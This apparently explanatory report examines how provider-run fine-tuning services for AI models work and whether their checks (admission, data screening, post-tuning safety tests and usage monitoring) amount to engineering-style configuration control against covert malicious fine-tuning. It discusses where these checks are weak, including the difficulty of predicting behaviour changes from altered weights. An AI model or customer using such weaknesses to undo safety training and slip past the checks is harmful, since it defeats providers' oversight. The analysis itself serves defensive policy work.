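# Provider-controlled fine-tuning of AI models and the problem of covert malicious training

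## How a provider-run fine-tuning service works

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model, called the base model, on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Several AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends examples to the company, called the provider, which trains the base model on them and runs the resulting model on its own machines. The customer uses this model over the internet and never receives a copy.

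Customers typically fine-tune a model for routine purposes, such as sorting support tickets or writing in a house style. But a customer could also use the service to try to make a model harmful while passing the provider's checks. This is called covert malicious fine-tuning. The checks form a gate between the customer's request to fine-tune and the use of the resulting model. Engineers who manage changes to aircraft or medical devices would want to know whether this gate amounts to configuration control, which means identifying, assessing, approving, verifying and recording every change to an approved version of a product.

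### Weights, training and safety training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The procedure uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the procedure. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 research post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that today's leading models have more than a trillion weights and were trained on tens of trillions of tokens.

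Training is what sets the weights. A program runs the model on a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. Then it moves to the next passage. Fine-tuning on example answers repeats this procedure with the customer's data, starting from finished weights instead of random ones. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as finding the weights $\Phi$ that maximise

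$$\sum_{(x,y)\in Z}\ \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $Z$ is the dataset, $x$ is a request, $y$ is the desired answer and $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$. In words: make each token of the desired answer as probable as possible, given the request and the part of the answer that comes before it.

A model trained only on raw text will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Providers therefore give it safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. This training doesn't add a separate component. It changes the same weights that store the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, and a customer's fine-tuning changes those weights too.

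### What fine-tuning adds to prompts and documents

A customer can change a model's behaviour considerably without training it. The simplest way is to write instructions, perhaps with a few sample answers, into the prompt, which is the text sent to the model with each request. Another is retrieval, in which software searches the customer's own documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Neither method changes the model's weights, so if the next request leaves out the instructions, the model behaves as it did before.

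OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* advises customers to work on their prompts first, since that may be all they need. Fine-tuning is worth its cost when a customer has more examples than fit in a single prompt, or wants to stop paying to send the same long instructions thousands of times a day. It can also make a small, cheap model perform as well as a larger one on a single task. It is a poor way to teach facts, and OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends retrieval for entirely new knowledge. A shop whose returns policy changes every month should therefore keep the policy in a document the model can look up and fine-tune, if at all, for tone. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning through its Foundry platform, also suggests combining the two by training a model to make better use of retrieved passages and ignore irrelevant ones.

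Another difference is that instructions in a prompt arrive in plain text with every request, while fine-tuning moves them into the weights. An ordinary-looking request may then trigger behaviour that nothing in its wording reveals. This difference matters more to the provider than to the customer.

### Three kinds of fine-tuning

OpenAI and Microsoft have both offered the same three kinds, which differ in what the customer supplies.

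In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies requests with the right answers, and the model learns to reproduce the pattern. A support desk might pair "I was charged twice this month" with the label "billing". Microsoft advises most customers to start with this method because it covers the widest range of uses.

Preference-based fine-tuning suits cases where no single answer is correct but some are better than others. The customer supplies a request with two answers and marks the preferred one. Training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely relative to answers like the other. The usual method is called direct preference optimisation. OpenAI illustrates it with an invented company that wants its support assistant to sound warm. When a shopper asks when a gadget will arrive, the preferred reply enthusiastically offers to track it down, while the rejected one curtly demands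 the order number. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes a setting between 0 and 2, with higher values keeping the model closer to its earlier behaviour. OpenAI suggests supervised training on some of the preferred answers first, then training on the comparisons.

Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the example answers with a scoring rule. The customer supplies requests and a grader, a program or another language model that gives each answer a score. For each request, the provider's system draws several answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a firm that has to fill in security questionnaires from its clients. The model must answer "yes", "no" or "needs review" and add a short explanation. Half the score depends on whether the label matches the reference answer,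 and the other half on a second model's rating of the explanation. The method works only if the model sometimes gets the task right, because otherwise there is no good answer to reward.

When fine-tuning uses a grader, the training file may contain only questions and reference values, while the grader defines much of what the customer wants.

### Low-rank adaptation

Changing all of a model's weights for each customer would be expensive because every customer would need a full-sized copy. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developed at Microsoft by Hu and colleagues, avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones.

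A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted version is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Their product has the same shape as $W_0$, so the two can be added. The saving comes from choosing a small $r$, the rank. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, $d$ and $k$ can both be 12,288, which makes about 151 million numbers in the matrix. With $r = 4$, $B$ and $A$ hold 98,304 between them. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the product is zero too, and training begins from precisely the base model's behaviour.

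Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices in this way, which cut the file saved for each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. A small file can still produce a large change in behaviour. Thinking Machines Lab found that well-configured low-rank adaptation learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind when the dataset contained more than the added weights could store, and in some experiments when each adjustment used a large batch of examples. It also did worse when the added weights covered only the model's attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another.

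LoRA suits providers because one server can hold a single base model in memory alongside many customers' added weights. IBM's *Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine tuning* describes a commercial service of this kind, in which training leaves the base weights unchanged and the system adds the customer's weights to them when the model answers. OpenAI's customer guide mentions only that OpenAI uses the uploaded data to update the model's weights.

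### One job from upload to first use

Suppose a software firm wants to sort incoming support messages into "billing", "technical fault", "account access" and "other". OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the steps the firm would follow, although OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service.

The firm first collects real messages and writes the correct label for each. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples but recommends starting with 50 good ones. If 50 make no difference, it advises rethinking the task before adding more. The firm also keeps some labelled messages out of training so it can test the model on them later. It puts the 50 training examples into a text file, with one message and its correct label on each line.

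The uploaded file receives an identifier. The firm then creates a job by naming the base model, the training file and the method. The base model can itself be the product of an earlier fine-tuning job. The new job gets its own identifier, and OpenAI reports its status as validating files, queued, running, succeeded, failed or cancelled. The data goes through automated screening before training. For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI specifies that this screening starts with the job rather than the upload, and that a file that has passed once can be reused without delay.

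Training goes through the examples several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. The sample job in OpenAI's guide ran for 10 epochs, updated the model's weights after every example, and finished about 15 minutes after it was created, though larger jobs can take hours. With the same settings, the firm's 50 examples would produce 500 updates.

At the end of each epoch, the system saves a checkpoint, which is a complete working version of the model. It keeps the last three, so one job can leave several usable models. If a model improves early on but then starts memorising its examples and does worse on new messages, the firm can go back to a checkpoint from before that happened.

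Once training ends, OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories, such as harassment and instructions for self-harm, and blocks it if too many answers in a category fail. The support-desk classifier passes, and the firm receives a model identifier. The identifier starts with "ft:", followed by the base model's name, the customer's organisation and a unique string. The customer may add a label of up to 64 characters, according to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the technical reference for the service.

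To use the fine-tuned model, the firm replaces the model name in the requests its software already sends to OpenAI with the new identifier. When the software sends a message about a double charge, the model returns the word "billing". The firm then runs the messages it had set aside through both the base model and the new one to see whether fine-tuning was worthwhile. The weights never leave the provider. Microsoft states that customers have exclusive use of the models it fine-tunes for them on its own machines and can delete them at any time, but cannot download them.

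### Where the provider can intervene

Since the whole job runs on the provider's machines, the provider has four chances to step in.

Before any job exists, the provider can decide who may fine-tune and which models they may change, which is called admission. When the customer submits a file, the provider can inspect it before training begins, which is called data screening. In Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, for instance, a job fails if the system finds violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content in the data above a set severity level, and the customer gets a message naming the categories.

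After training, the provider can question the finished model directly. Safety tests at this stage, before the customer may use the model, are called post-tuning evaluation. Microsoft does this by simulating a conversation with the new model and measuring how often it produces harmful answers. While the model is in service, every request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can observe what people ask and what the model answers. This is called usage monitoring.

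An open-weight model offers none of these chances, because anyone can download its weights and change them without the developer's involvement. The developer sees no application, training file, finished model or conversations. The software is free, and the training can run on a rented machine. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gives simple instructions in its guide *LoRA Without Regret* for reproducing the Thinking Machines Lab results at home.

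The difference between the two arrangements depends on the model, though, not on the company that sells the training. Microsoft has added open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, to the service where it fine-tunes OpenAI's closed models. When a customer fine-tunes an open-weight model there, Microsoft still holds the data and the resulting model. But a customer who objects to the checks can download the same weights and train them elsewhere, which a customer fine-tuning GPT-4.1 cannot do.

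### Detection rate and false positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a check works at any of the four points. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the check catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are harmful. Its check flags 18 of the 20 harmful jobs, a detection rate of 90 per cent, and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Even with these rates, nearly three quarters of the 67 flagged jobs come from honest customers. If only 2 of the 1,000 jobs were harmful, the same check would delay about 50 honest customers to catch an average of 1.8 dishonest ones.

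A check's detection rate means little without its false positive rate, because either is easy to perfect alone. Blocking every job gives a detection rate of 100 per cent, and approving every job gives a false positive rate of zero. Many checks produce a score, and the provider chooses the score at which a job is flagged. Lowering that threshold catches more harmful jobs but also blocks more harmless ones.

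## What engineers mean by configuration control

A provider could run a check with an excellent detection rate and still not know which customer's data went into which model, who approved that model for use, or how to undo the change. Engineers handle such matters through configuration control. Their standards treat it as part of configuration management, which also includes planning and choosing what to control.

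Configuration control exists because complicated products go wrong when nobody is sure what is in them. NASA warns in its systems engineering handbook that poor configuration management can lead to ineffective or unsafe products, and that a project team may have to explain why misidentified parts are causing major problems.

Several standards set out the vocabulary. ISO's *Quality management* (2017), usually called ISO 10007, offers guidance for any product or service. The engineers' association IEEE (1998) wrote its standard 828 for software, including software whose failure could endanger people. A later edition (IEEE, 2012) extended it to whole systems, but was made inactive in 2023, and IEEE has authorised a revision. SAE's *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019) applies to anything from an aeroplane to a machine screw. *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of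 Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), numbered SP 800-128, covers computer security in US federal agencies. The standards differ in wording but describe much the same sequence of work.

### Configuration items and baselines

A configuration item is a part of a product that engineers name, track and change as a unit. Johnson and colleagues define it as an identifiable part of a system that is "a discrete target of configuration control processes". An item can be a program, a group of servers, a document or the whole system. Dividing a system more finely gives more control but more paperwork, so one organisation may treat all its laptops as a single item while another tracks each one. IEEE also allows for items that the user never sees, such as test cases and compilers. A compiler turns source code into a program that can run, and a different compiler can produce a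 different program from the same source.

A baseline is a set of specifications for a system or item that the responsible people have formally reviewed and agreed on at a given time. After that, it can be changed only through the change control procedure. ISO describes it as approved information that serves as a reference for later work. The baseline is therefore a description of the product, and engineers can compare an actual product, such as a car, with it to find differences.

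A project may have several baselines as its design matures. NASA normally uses four. The first sets out what the whole system must do, and the second divides those requirements among its parts. The third describes the detailed design, and the fourth describes the system when it is ready for flight. Replacing one baseline with another implies that somebody approved every difference between them. Johnson and colleagues advise keeping old baselines to restore a working version if the new one fails and to help investigators after an incident.

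### From request to record

A change begins with a change request. IEEE requires it to name the affected items and their versions, the requester and their organisation, the date, the urgency, the need for the change and the change itself. The organisation records the request and then decides whether it needs to go through the full change control process. Guidance from Johnson and colleagues allows an organisation to exempt some types of change or approve them in advance, so routine work doesn't have to wait for a committee. Even an emergency change gets a review, though the review may come after the change is made.

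The next stage is change impact analysis, which means working out, before approval, what the change could affect and what engineers must retest. For a security change, Johnson and colleagues divide the work into five steps. The analysts understand the change, look for weaknesses it would introduce, estimate how likely and how serious the resulting harm would be, examine its effect on existing protections, and plan safeguards for any risk they can't accept. The fourth step is easy to neglect. In Johnson and colleagues' example, upgrading a database that supports a system's audit records may be harmless in itself, but the system might stop keeping those records during the upgrade.

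Testing then confirms the effects that the analysts predicted or reveals others. The results go to whoever has the authority to approve the change, often a group called a configuration control board. IEEE allows a board to be one person. ISO says that before approving a change, this authority should verify that the change is necessary, its consequences are acceptable, the paperwork is in order, and the plan for carrying it out is satisfactory. An older edition of SAE's standard, excerpted in GlobalSpec's *National Consensus Standard for Configuration Management*, defines approval as authorisation from a designated authority that a product, process or piece of information is complete and suitable for its use. A board can approve a change on condition that the engineers add further protections.

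After staff make the change, someone has to verify that the product now contains what the board approved and that it works. The request stays open until then. A sound change can still cause harm if a technician installs it badly. IEEE requires the completed record to give the original request, the affected items and versions, the dates of verification and release with the person or group responsible for each, and the identifier of the new version.

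Status accounting means keeping such records for the whole product. ISO's definition includes the current configuration information, the status of every proposed change and the progress of every approved one. Good status accounting lets an engineer find out what was in a product on a given day and which changes were waiting for a decision.

A configuration audit compares the product with its records and requirements. Some organisations divide it into a functional audit, which checks whether the product performs as required, and a physical audit, which checks whether it matches its documentation. Verification deals with one change, whereas an audit can find differences for which nobody filed a change request. IEEE requires at least one audit of each item before release. SEBoK's *Configuration Management*, part of an online guide to systems engineering, describes audits as independent evaluations,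 which suggests that the people who made the changes shouldn't be the only ones to inspect them.

Products can also drift after release. Johnson and colleagues therefore add continuing monitoring, in which software compares the running system with its baseline. One of their examples is a technician who installs a router for a test and forgets to remove it. Nobody requested the router, so even a careful review of requests would not have found it.

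### Why version control and access control are not enough

Software teams already use version control, which stores each version of a file along with who changed it and when. It makes changes visible and reversible, but it doesn't check whether they are correct. If a programmer types 12 where the design specifies 1.2, the system stores the 12. NASA mentions version control only as one feature, listed with others such as email notifications, to look for when choosing software to support configuration management.

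Access control limits who can make changes. Johnson and colleagues call it the enforcement side of the discipline, because without it nothing stops a person from making a change outside the approved process. But a programmer who is allowed to edit the file can still type 12 by mistake, and version control would only record the error. Configuration control adds a review of the change itself by someone with the evidence and authority to refuse it.

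### A changed braking threshold

Suppose a carmaker sells a car that brakes automatically when a collision is near. The software calculates the time left before impact by dividing the distance to the obstacle by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and brakes when that time falls below 1.4 seconds. (The figures in this example are invented.) Drivers complain that the car sometimes brakes for parked vehicles on bends, so an engineer submits a request to lower the threshold to 1.2 seconds. In the request, the engineer identifies the software as braking software version 4.2, gives the reason for the change and attaches the complaints.

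The analysts first work out what the lower threshold would do to the car's ability to stop. If braking takes $d$ seconds to begin and then slows the car at a constant rate $a$, the highest speed from which it can stop short of a stationary obstacle is

$$v_{\max} = 2a\,(T - d)$$

where $T$ is the threshold. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the present threshold gives 19.2 metres per second, or 69 kilometres per hour. The proposed one gives 58. The car's approved requirements call for it to stop from 60, so the change would break a safety requirement, and the analysts know this before anyone has touched the code. They propose 1.3 seconds, which gives 63.

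The analysts then trace what else depends on the threshold. They search the code and find three modules that read it. One controls the brakes, one tightens the seat belts, and one sounds a warning 0.8 seconds before braking begins, so the driver would now hear it 2.1 seconds before the predicted impact instead of 2.2. The lane-keeping software doesn't read the threshold or receive anything from these three modules, so the analysts leave its tests out of the plan.

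The engineers build a trial version and repeat the tests for the three modules. They drive a test car towards a dummy vehicle at 60 kilometres per hour, and the car stops about a metre short, as the calculation predicted. They also replay recordings of ordinary driving and find that the new threshold prevents most of the needless braking. The board reviews the analysis and the results, then approves the change. After the build, another engineer confirms that the release contains 1.3 rather than the 1.2 originally requested, and the company issues it as version 4.3.

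The record links the complaints, the rejected value, the calculation, the test results, the names of the people who approved the change and the new version number. The company keeps version 4.2 so that it can revert. If a car with version 4.3 hits something a year later, investigators can find out which threshold the car was using and why.

Safety standards turn these habits into requirements. ISO 26262, which covers electronic systems in road vehicles, requires an analysis of each requested change and its possible effect on safety, and a decision by authorised people. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, allows a software modification to start only after an authorised request. An impact analysis must then determine whether the modification requires a new hazard study and which development stages the engineers have to repeat. If the modification affects safety, they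 return to the appropriate stage and work forward from there. Under DO-178C, which applies to aircraft software, developers similarly trace a change to its origin and repeat their work from the point where the change affects the results.

Repeating only the affected work saves a lot of money, but it makes the impact analysis critical. If the analysts had missed the seat-belt module, nobody would have retested it. For the most demanding systems, IEC 61508 therefore recommends revalidating the complete system.

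### Effects that follow a known structure

Engineers doing impact analysis assume that they can trace a change's effects through a known structure. The braking analysts could find the three modules because people had divided the software into parts, given each part a job and written down the connections. The standards reflect the same assumption. Johnson and colleagues describe configuration items as a way to break a system into manageable parts, and they tell analysts to consider other components that depend on the one being changed. IEEE says the formality of the process should depend partly on a change's impact "within the configuration structure".

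The assumption is never entirely true, even of conventional software. Two programs on the same processor can interfere with each other's timing even if no code connects them. This is one reason Johnson and colleagues want engineers to follow the analysis with testing, and to do a second analysis after the change goes live. But engineers can still use the structure to decide where to look first and to justify leaving some things alone.

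A language model's developers also know its structure, in the sense that they know how many matrices it has and in what order the calculation uses them. But they have no parts list that matches behaviours to weights. Training adjusted all the weights together, and nobody assigned one matrix to billing questions and another to refusing help with a crime.

Even low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, can alter every entry in a large matrix. The provider can state exactly what changed and can undo it by removing the added weights, so the change may be easier to identify and reverse than many mechanical changes. But its effects are hard to predict, because no formula like the one for stopping speed can be used to calculate from the changed weights how the model will answer a new question.

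A training file that pairs support messages with the label "billing" suggests a narrow change, but that is an inference from the customer's apparent purpose, not the result of tracing effects through the model. The braking analysts could leave out the lane-keeping tests because they had looked for a connection and found none. A provider that left out its test for self-harm instructions because the customer seemed to want only to sort messages would have no comparable evidence.

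The remaining option is to retest the whole product, which is expensive. For the car, this is demanding but feasible. The braking software takes a few measured inputs, and a car that stops in time from 50 and 60 kilometres per hour will very likely do so from 55 under the same conditions. A language model accepts any text, and its answer to one request is much weaker evidence about its answer to another. Tests can still find harmful behaviour, and a provider that runs many varied tests has better grounds for release than one that runs few. Without tracing, though, it is hard to say when the provider has tested enough.

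### Six tests for a system of control

SAE designed the principles in its standard so that an organisation could turn them into a checklist for judging a configuration management programme. A shorter checklist, drawn from the standards together, has six tests:

1. Every change passes through the control. A carmaker fails this test if a garage can load a different braking threshold without the company's approval, however good the company's own review is.

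2. The organisation identifies and records each change. The record has to connect the request, the exact content of the change, the decision and the resulting version, so that someone who wasn't there can reconstruct what happened.

3. Someone assesses the effects beforehand. The assessment must consider parts of the product that the change was not meant to touch, and it must come early enough to alter or stop the change, as it did when the analysts replaced 1.2 seconds with 1.3.

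4. Release depends on evidence. Running tests is not enough if the product ships whatever the results. A bad result, or a missing one, has to be able to block release.

5. The organisation can reverse the change. This takes a stored copy of the earlier version, a way to put it back into service and some means of finding every product that has the new one.

6. The baseline is stable. It may change, but only through the same control. If a supplier quietly fits weaker brakes, the carmaker's stopping tests no longer describe the cars it sells, even though nobody has altered the threshold.

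## Who may fine-tune which models

Before any other check, the provider decides which customers to admit, and those it turns away never submit a training file. It can also choose which models customers may fine-tune, limit the training methods, and set terms of use. It can combine these choices, for example by letting anyone with an account train an old, small model on example answers while reserving its best model for a few firms it knows.

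### From open sign-up to invitation

The loosest policy is open sign-up, which lets any organisation with an account start a job. OpenAI introduced it for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. OpenAI reported that by April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. Even 200,000 models in eight months would be about 800 a day. Staff could hardly review the purpose of each one, so a provider at this scale has to rely mostly on automated checks later in the process.

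A provider can instead choose its customers one at a time. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o fine-tuning with a handful of "trusted partners" for a couple of months before opening it to other developers. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* describes a similar preview of reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model with a scoring rule. The selected partners included Thomson Reuters, which used the method to improve its analysis of legal documents. These trials were at least partly product tests. OpenAI said it used the GPT-4o trial to learn about the partners' uses, which is different from investigating whether they could be trusted.

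Microsoft similarly limits who can fine-tune GPT-5 on its Foundry platform. In May 2026 it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of the model from preview to what it calls gated general availability, which in practice means by invitation. Microsoft tells interested customers to contact their account team and gives no reason for the limit in its guide. When GPT-5 launched in 2025, Microsoft also required customers to register and meet its eligibility criteria just to use the model.

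OpenAI and Microsoft have both restricted fine-tuning to existing customers while phasing models out. Eligibility depends on dates and past use rather than vetting. In February 2026 Microsoft advertised that firms had until 31 March to become fine-tuning customers for GPT-4o, and encouraged them to move their training data to Foundry. For models it has scheduled for retirement, Microsoft defines an existing customer as a subscription to Azure, its cloud service, that has already deployed that exact version. A new subscription opened by the same company doesn't qualify. A hospital that Microsoft has served for ten years could therefore be barred from fine-tuning a model that a little-known firm could keep fine-tuning because it had deployed it once.

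The strictest policy is to offer no fine-tuning for a model, even to customers who may use it. OpenAI is now moving to this policy for all its models.

### OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

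Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep working until their base models are shut down. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their "mini" versions, on 14 January 2027, and the fine-tuned versions will stop working then too. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will be able to use the result for little more than a week. OpenAI announced the shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although it usually gives at least six months' notice for generally available models.

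OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives an earlier shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* said that o4-mini was the only model then available for reinforcement fine-tuning. If so, that method ended at OpenAI in October, more than two months before the general closing date.

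OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. In 2025 it had compared fine-tuning a GPT model to tailoring a shop-bought suit. The closure reduces the number of people who could attempt covert malicious fine-tuning through OpenAI, but the reasons OpenAI gave were cost and demand, not misuse.

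OpenAI also said it would add no new models to the fine-tuning service while winding it down. It recommends GPT-6 Luna to replace GPT-4.1, so customers who move will have to get the behaviour they want through prompts, retrieved documents and other software around the model.

### Where customers can still fine-tune

Microsoft also offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models and sets its own timetable, so OpenAI's decision alone doesn't determine who may fine-tune them. Under Microsoft's schedule as of June 2026, existing customers can train GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and use the fine-tuned models until October 2027. New customers can train them only until the base models retire, on dates set between 1 and 16 October 2026. Microsoft has changed these dates before. In February, it guaranteed GPT-4o training only until the end of September. If it kept to the June schedule,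 a firm that wants to fine-tune one of OpenAI's closed models for the first time in December 2026 needs an invitation to fine-tune GPT-5.

Microsoft has meanwhile made other kinds of fine-tuning easier to start. In 2025, alongside the open-weight models it added to Foundry, it introduced half-price training on spare computing capacity. In *From fine-tuning to shared serving* (2026), Microsoft announced a preview of a service that runs several compatible sets of added weights together, so that each set doesn't need its own computing capacity. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, listed training among the areas updated in November.

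In May 2026, Sawers reported that enterprise customers could still fine-tune other closed models, namely Google's Gemini through its Vertex AI platform and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, Tinker, started with open-weight models. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* reports that users had to request access when it launched in October 2025. Early users came from Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and their projects included theorem proving and chemistry. Tinker gives customers basic operations, such as running examples through the model and calculating how to adjust its weights, which they can combine into their own training methods. This is useful for research, but the provider may learn less from a customer's choice of method than it would if the customer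 had picked one from a short menu.

| Service | Models | Who can start new training | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | OpenAI, late 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 | Microsoft, June 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5, reinforcement only | Invited customers | Microsoft, June 2026 |
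| Microsoft Foundry | Open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B | Foundry customers, in a public preview | Microsoft, 2025 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini | Enterprise customers | Sawers, May 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude | Enterprise customers | Sawers, May 2026 |
| Tinker | Open-weight models, including Qwen-235B-A22B | Users who requested access at launch | InfoQ, October 2025 |

Customers can't download the models that OpenAI and Microsoft fine-tune for them. But they can download some base models and run them wherever they like, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. A customer who leaves Tinker can start again elsewhere from the same open-weight base model.

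### Terms of use

Providers also set rules that customers agree to follow. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the weights the company makes available and any modified versions, whether people download them or use them through Tinker. It forbids using them for fraud, malicious code, weapons capable of mass casualties and many other purposes. It also forbids attempts to disable or remove measures built into the model, which seems to cover fine-tuning meant to undo safety training. A customer who offers the model to others through a product is also responsible for those users' compliance.

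Someone who plans to break these terms can still accept them, so the terms alone keep out very few malicious customers. They mainly give the provider grounds to act against a customer it catches. The provider can then stop serving a model that runs on its own machines, but it can't recall weights that somebody has downloaded.

A provider may also have to reconsider a customer it has already accepted, since a customer that passed vetting can later get a new owner. After SpaceX acquired the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August 2026 that it would end its contract to supply Cursor with models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, and accused Elon Musk's companies of having broken contracts. OpenAI and Musk are not neutral judges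 of each other, and the dispute was about access to OpenAI's models in general, but the same thing could happen with fine-tuning.

### The case for restricting access

Restricting access can reduce the number of harmful jobs that reach the later checks. How much it helps depends on whether the provider can tell harmful customers from honest ones. If it receives $H$ harmful jobs, admission turns away a share $a$ of them, and later checks catch a share $d$ of the rest, the number that get through is

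$$H(1-a)(1-d)$$

In the earlier example, a provider has 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are harmful, and a data check that catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones. With open sign-up, 2 harmful jobs get through on average.

Suppose the provider now admits only half of the applicants, based on when they first signed up, which is unrelated to their intentions. The data check receives 10 harmful jobs and misses 1. The provider has stopped one more harmful job by turning away 490 honest customers.

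Vetting should do better because it examines the customers themselves. Suppose it turns away 80 per cent of the harmful jobs and 30 per cent of the honest ones. Four harmful jobs remain, and on average 0.4 gets through. The provider has stopped 1.6 more harmful jobs and refused 294 honest customers, or about 184 for each extra harmful job stopped. The percentages are invented, and the formula assumes that people who get past the vetting are no better than others at getting past the data check. Someone careful enough to build a convincing company may also be careful with the training file, in which case more harmful jobs would get through than the formula predicts.

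With fewer customers, the provider can also pay more attention to each. If an account manager knows that a firm wants to sort insurance claims, training data about something else will stand out. Vetting customers can't replace inspecting the data, though, because an honest firm may upload harmful examples it got from someone else and never read.

Allowing fine-tuning only on older models also limits the harm a customer could cause. Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help with something harmful, but it is a poor way to teach new facts, so the danger depends largely on what the base model can already do. The newest models that OpenAI's self-serve customers could train, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from April 2025. Withholding newer models helps most when they are much more capable than the best open-weight models.

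### What restricting access costs

The harm from restricting fine-tuning depends on how many customers still need it, and people who work with these models disagree about that. Sawers quotes Rinat Abdullin, founder of an AI consultancy, who thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with good prompts, tools and quality control. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize says a few companies with their own machine-learning teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else improves the software around the model. The blog post *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) presents both sides. Larger models keep getting better at more things, which reduces the need to adjust them. But their developers also concentrate on a handful of uses and train the models to work with the developers' own tools, which could leave them less suited to other uses.

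If Voss is right, most customers will lose little, but a small firm with an unusual need and no machine-learning team could lose a lot. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reports that prompts and retrieval are not enough to keep a personality consistent. Another worries that general models will never be accurate enough for their profession. These are forum complaints, and neither developer published a comparison. Still, better instruction-following doesn't remove every reason to fine-tune. One reason OpenAI lists is that customers can train on sensitive data without including examples of it in every request.

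Invitations also favour large firms. A bank probably has an account manager at Microsoft whom it can ask about GPT-5. A two-person company or a university department may have no such contact, and no track record to help it pass a review.

Restricting who can fine-tune closed models limits research. Researchers can use open-weight models to study how fine-tuning changes behaviour, but the results may not hold for a closed model with different safety training. They also can't test a provider's checks from outside if they can't submit fine-tuning jobs. A provider could invite researchers to test its checks, but it would then be choosing who examines it.

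Speakers of languages that AI models handle badly may have the strongest claim to fine-tuning access. Microsoft names language adaptation as a use for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI lists nuanced translation. A few sample sentences in a prompt can set a tone, but they are unlikely to make a model good at a language it handles badly. A model that follows instructions better in English may still write that language poorly. An open-weight model is an alternative if one handles the language well enough to build on and somebody has the skills to train it.

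These drawbacks are hardest to justify when access depends on sign-up dates or recent use, because the provider turns away newcomers without learning anything about them. A provider could instead leave older models open to everyone and vet customers for the stronger ones. It would then need to publish its criteria and accept applications from people without an account manager. Otherwise, a translation project for a small language would have little chance of getting access.

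## Screening the training data

After admission, the customer uploads a training file, which the provider can inspect before training begins. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that scores text for several categories of harm, such as violence, and flags it if any score passes a set threshold. The provider also needs a rule for handling flagged examples. It can reject the whole job, or remove those examples and train on the rest.

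### What Microsoft and OpenAI check

In documentation for GPT-4o and GPT-4, Microsoft states that customers can't change the screening thresholds for its four harm categories (violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm). A customer whose file fails the screening pays nothing and can fix the data and try again. Microsoft doesn't store the training data as part of the screening, which protects confidential files, but anyone later investigating why a harmful file passed would need the customer's upload to still exist.

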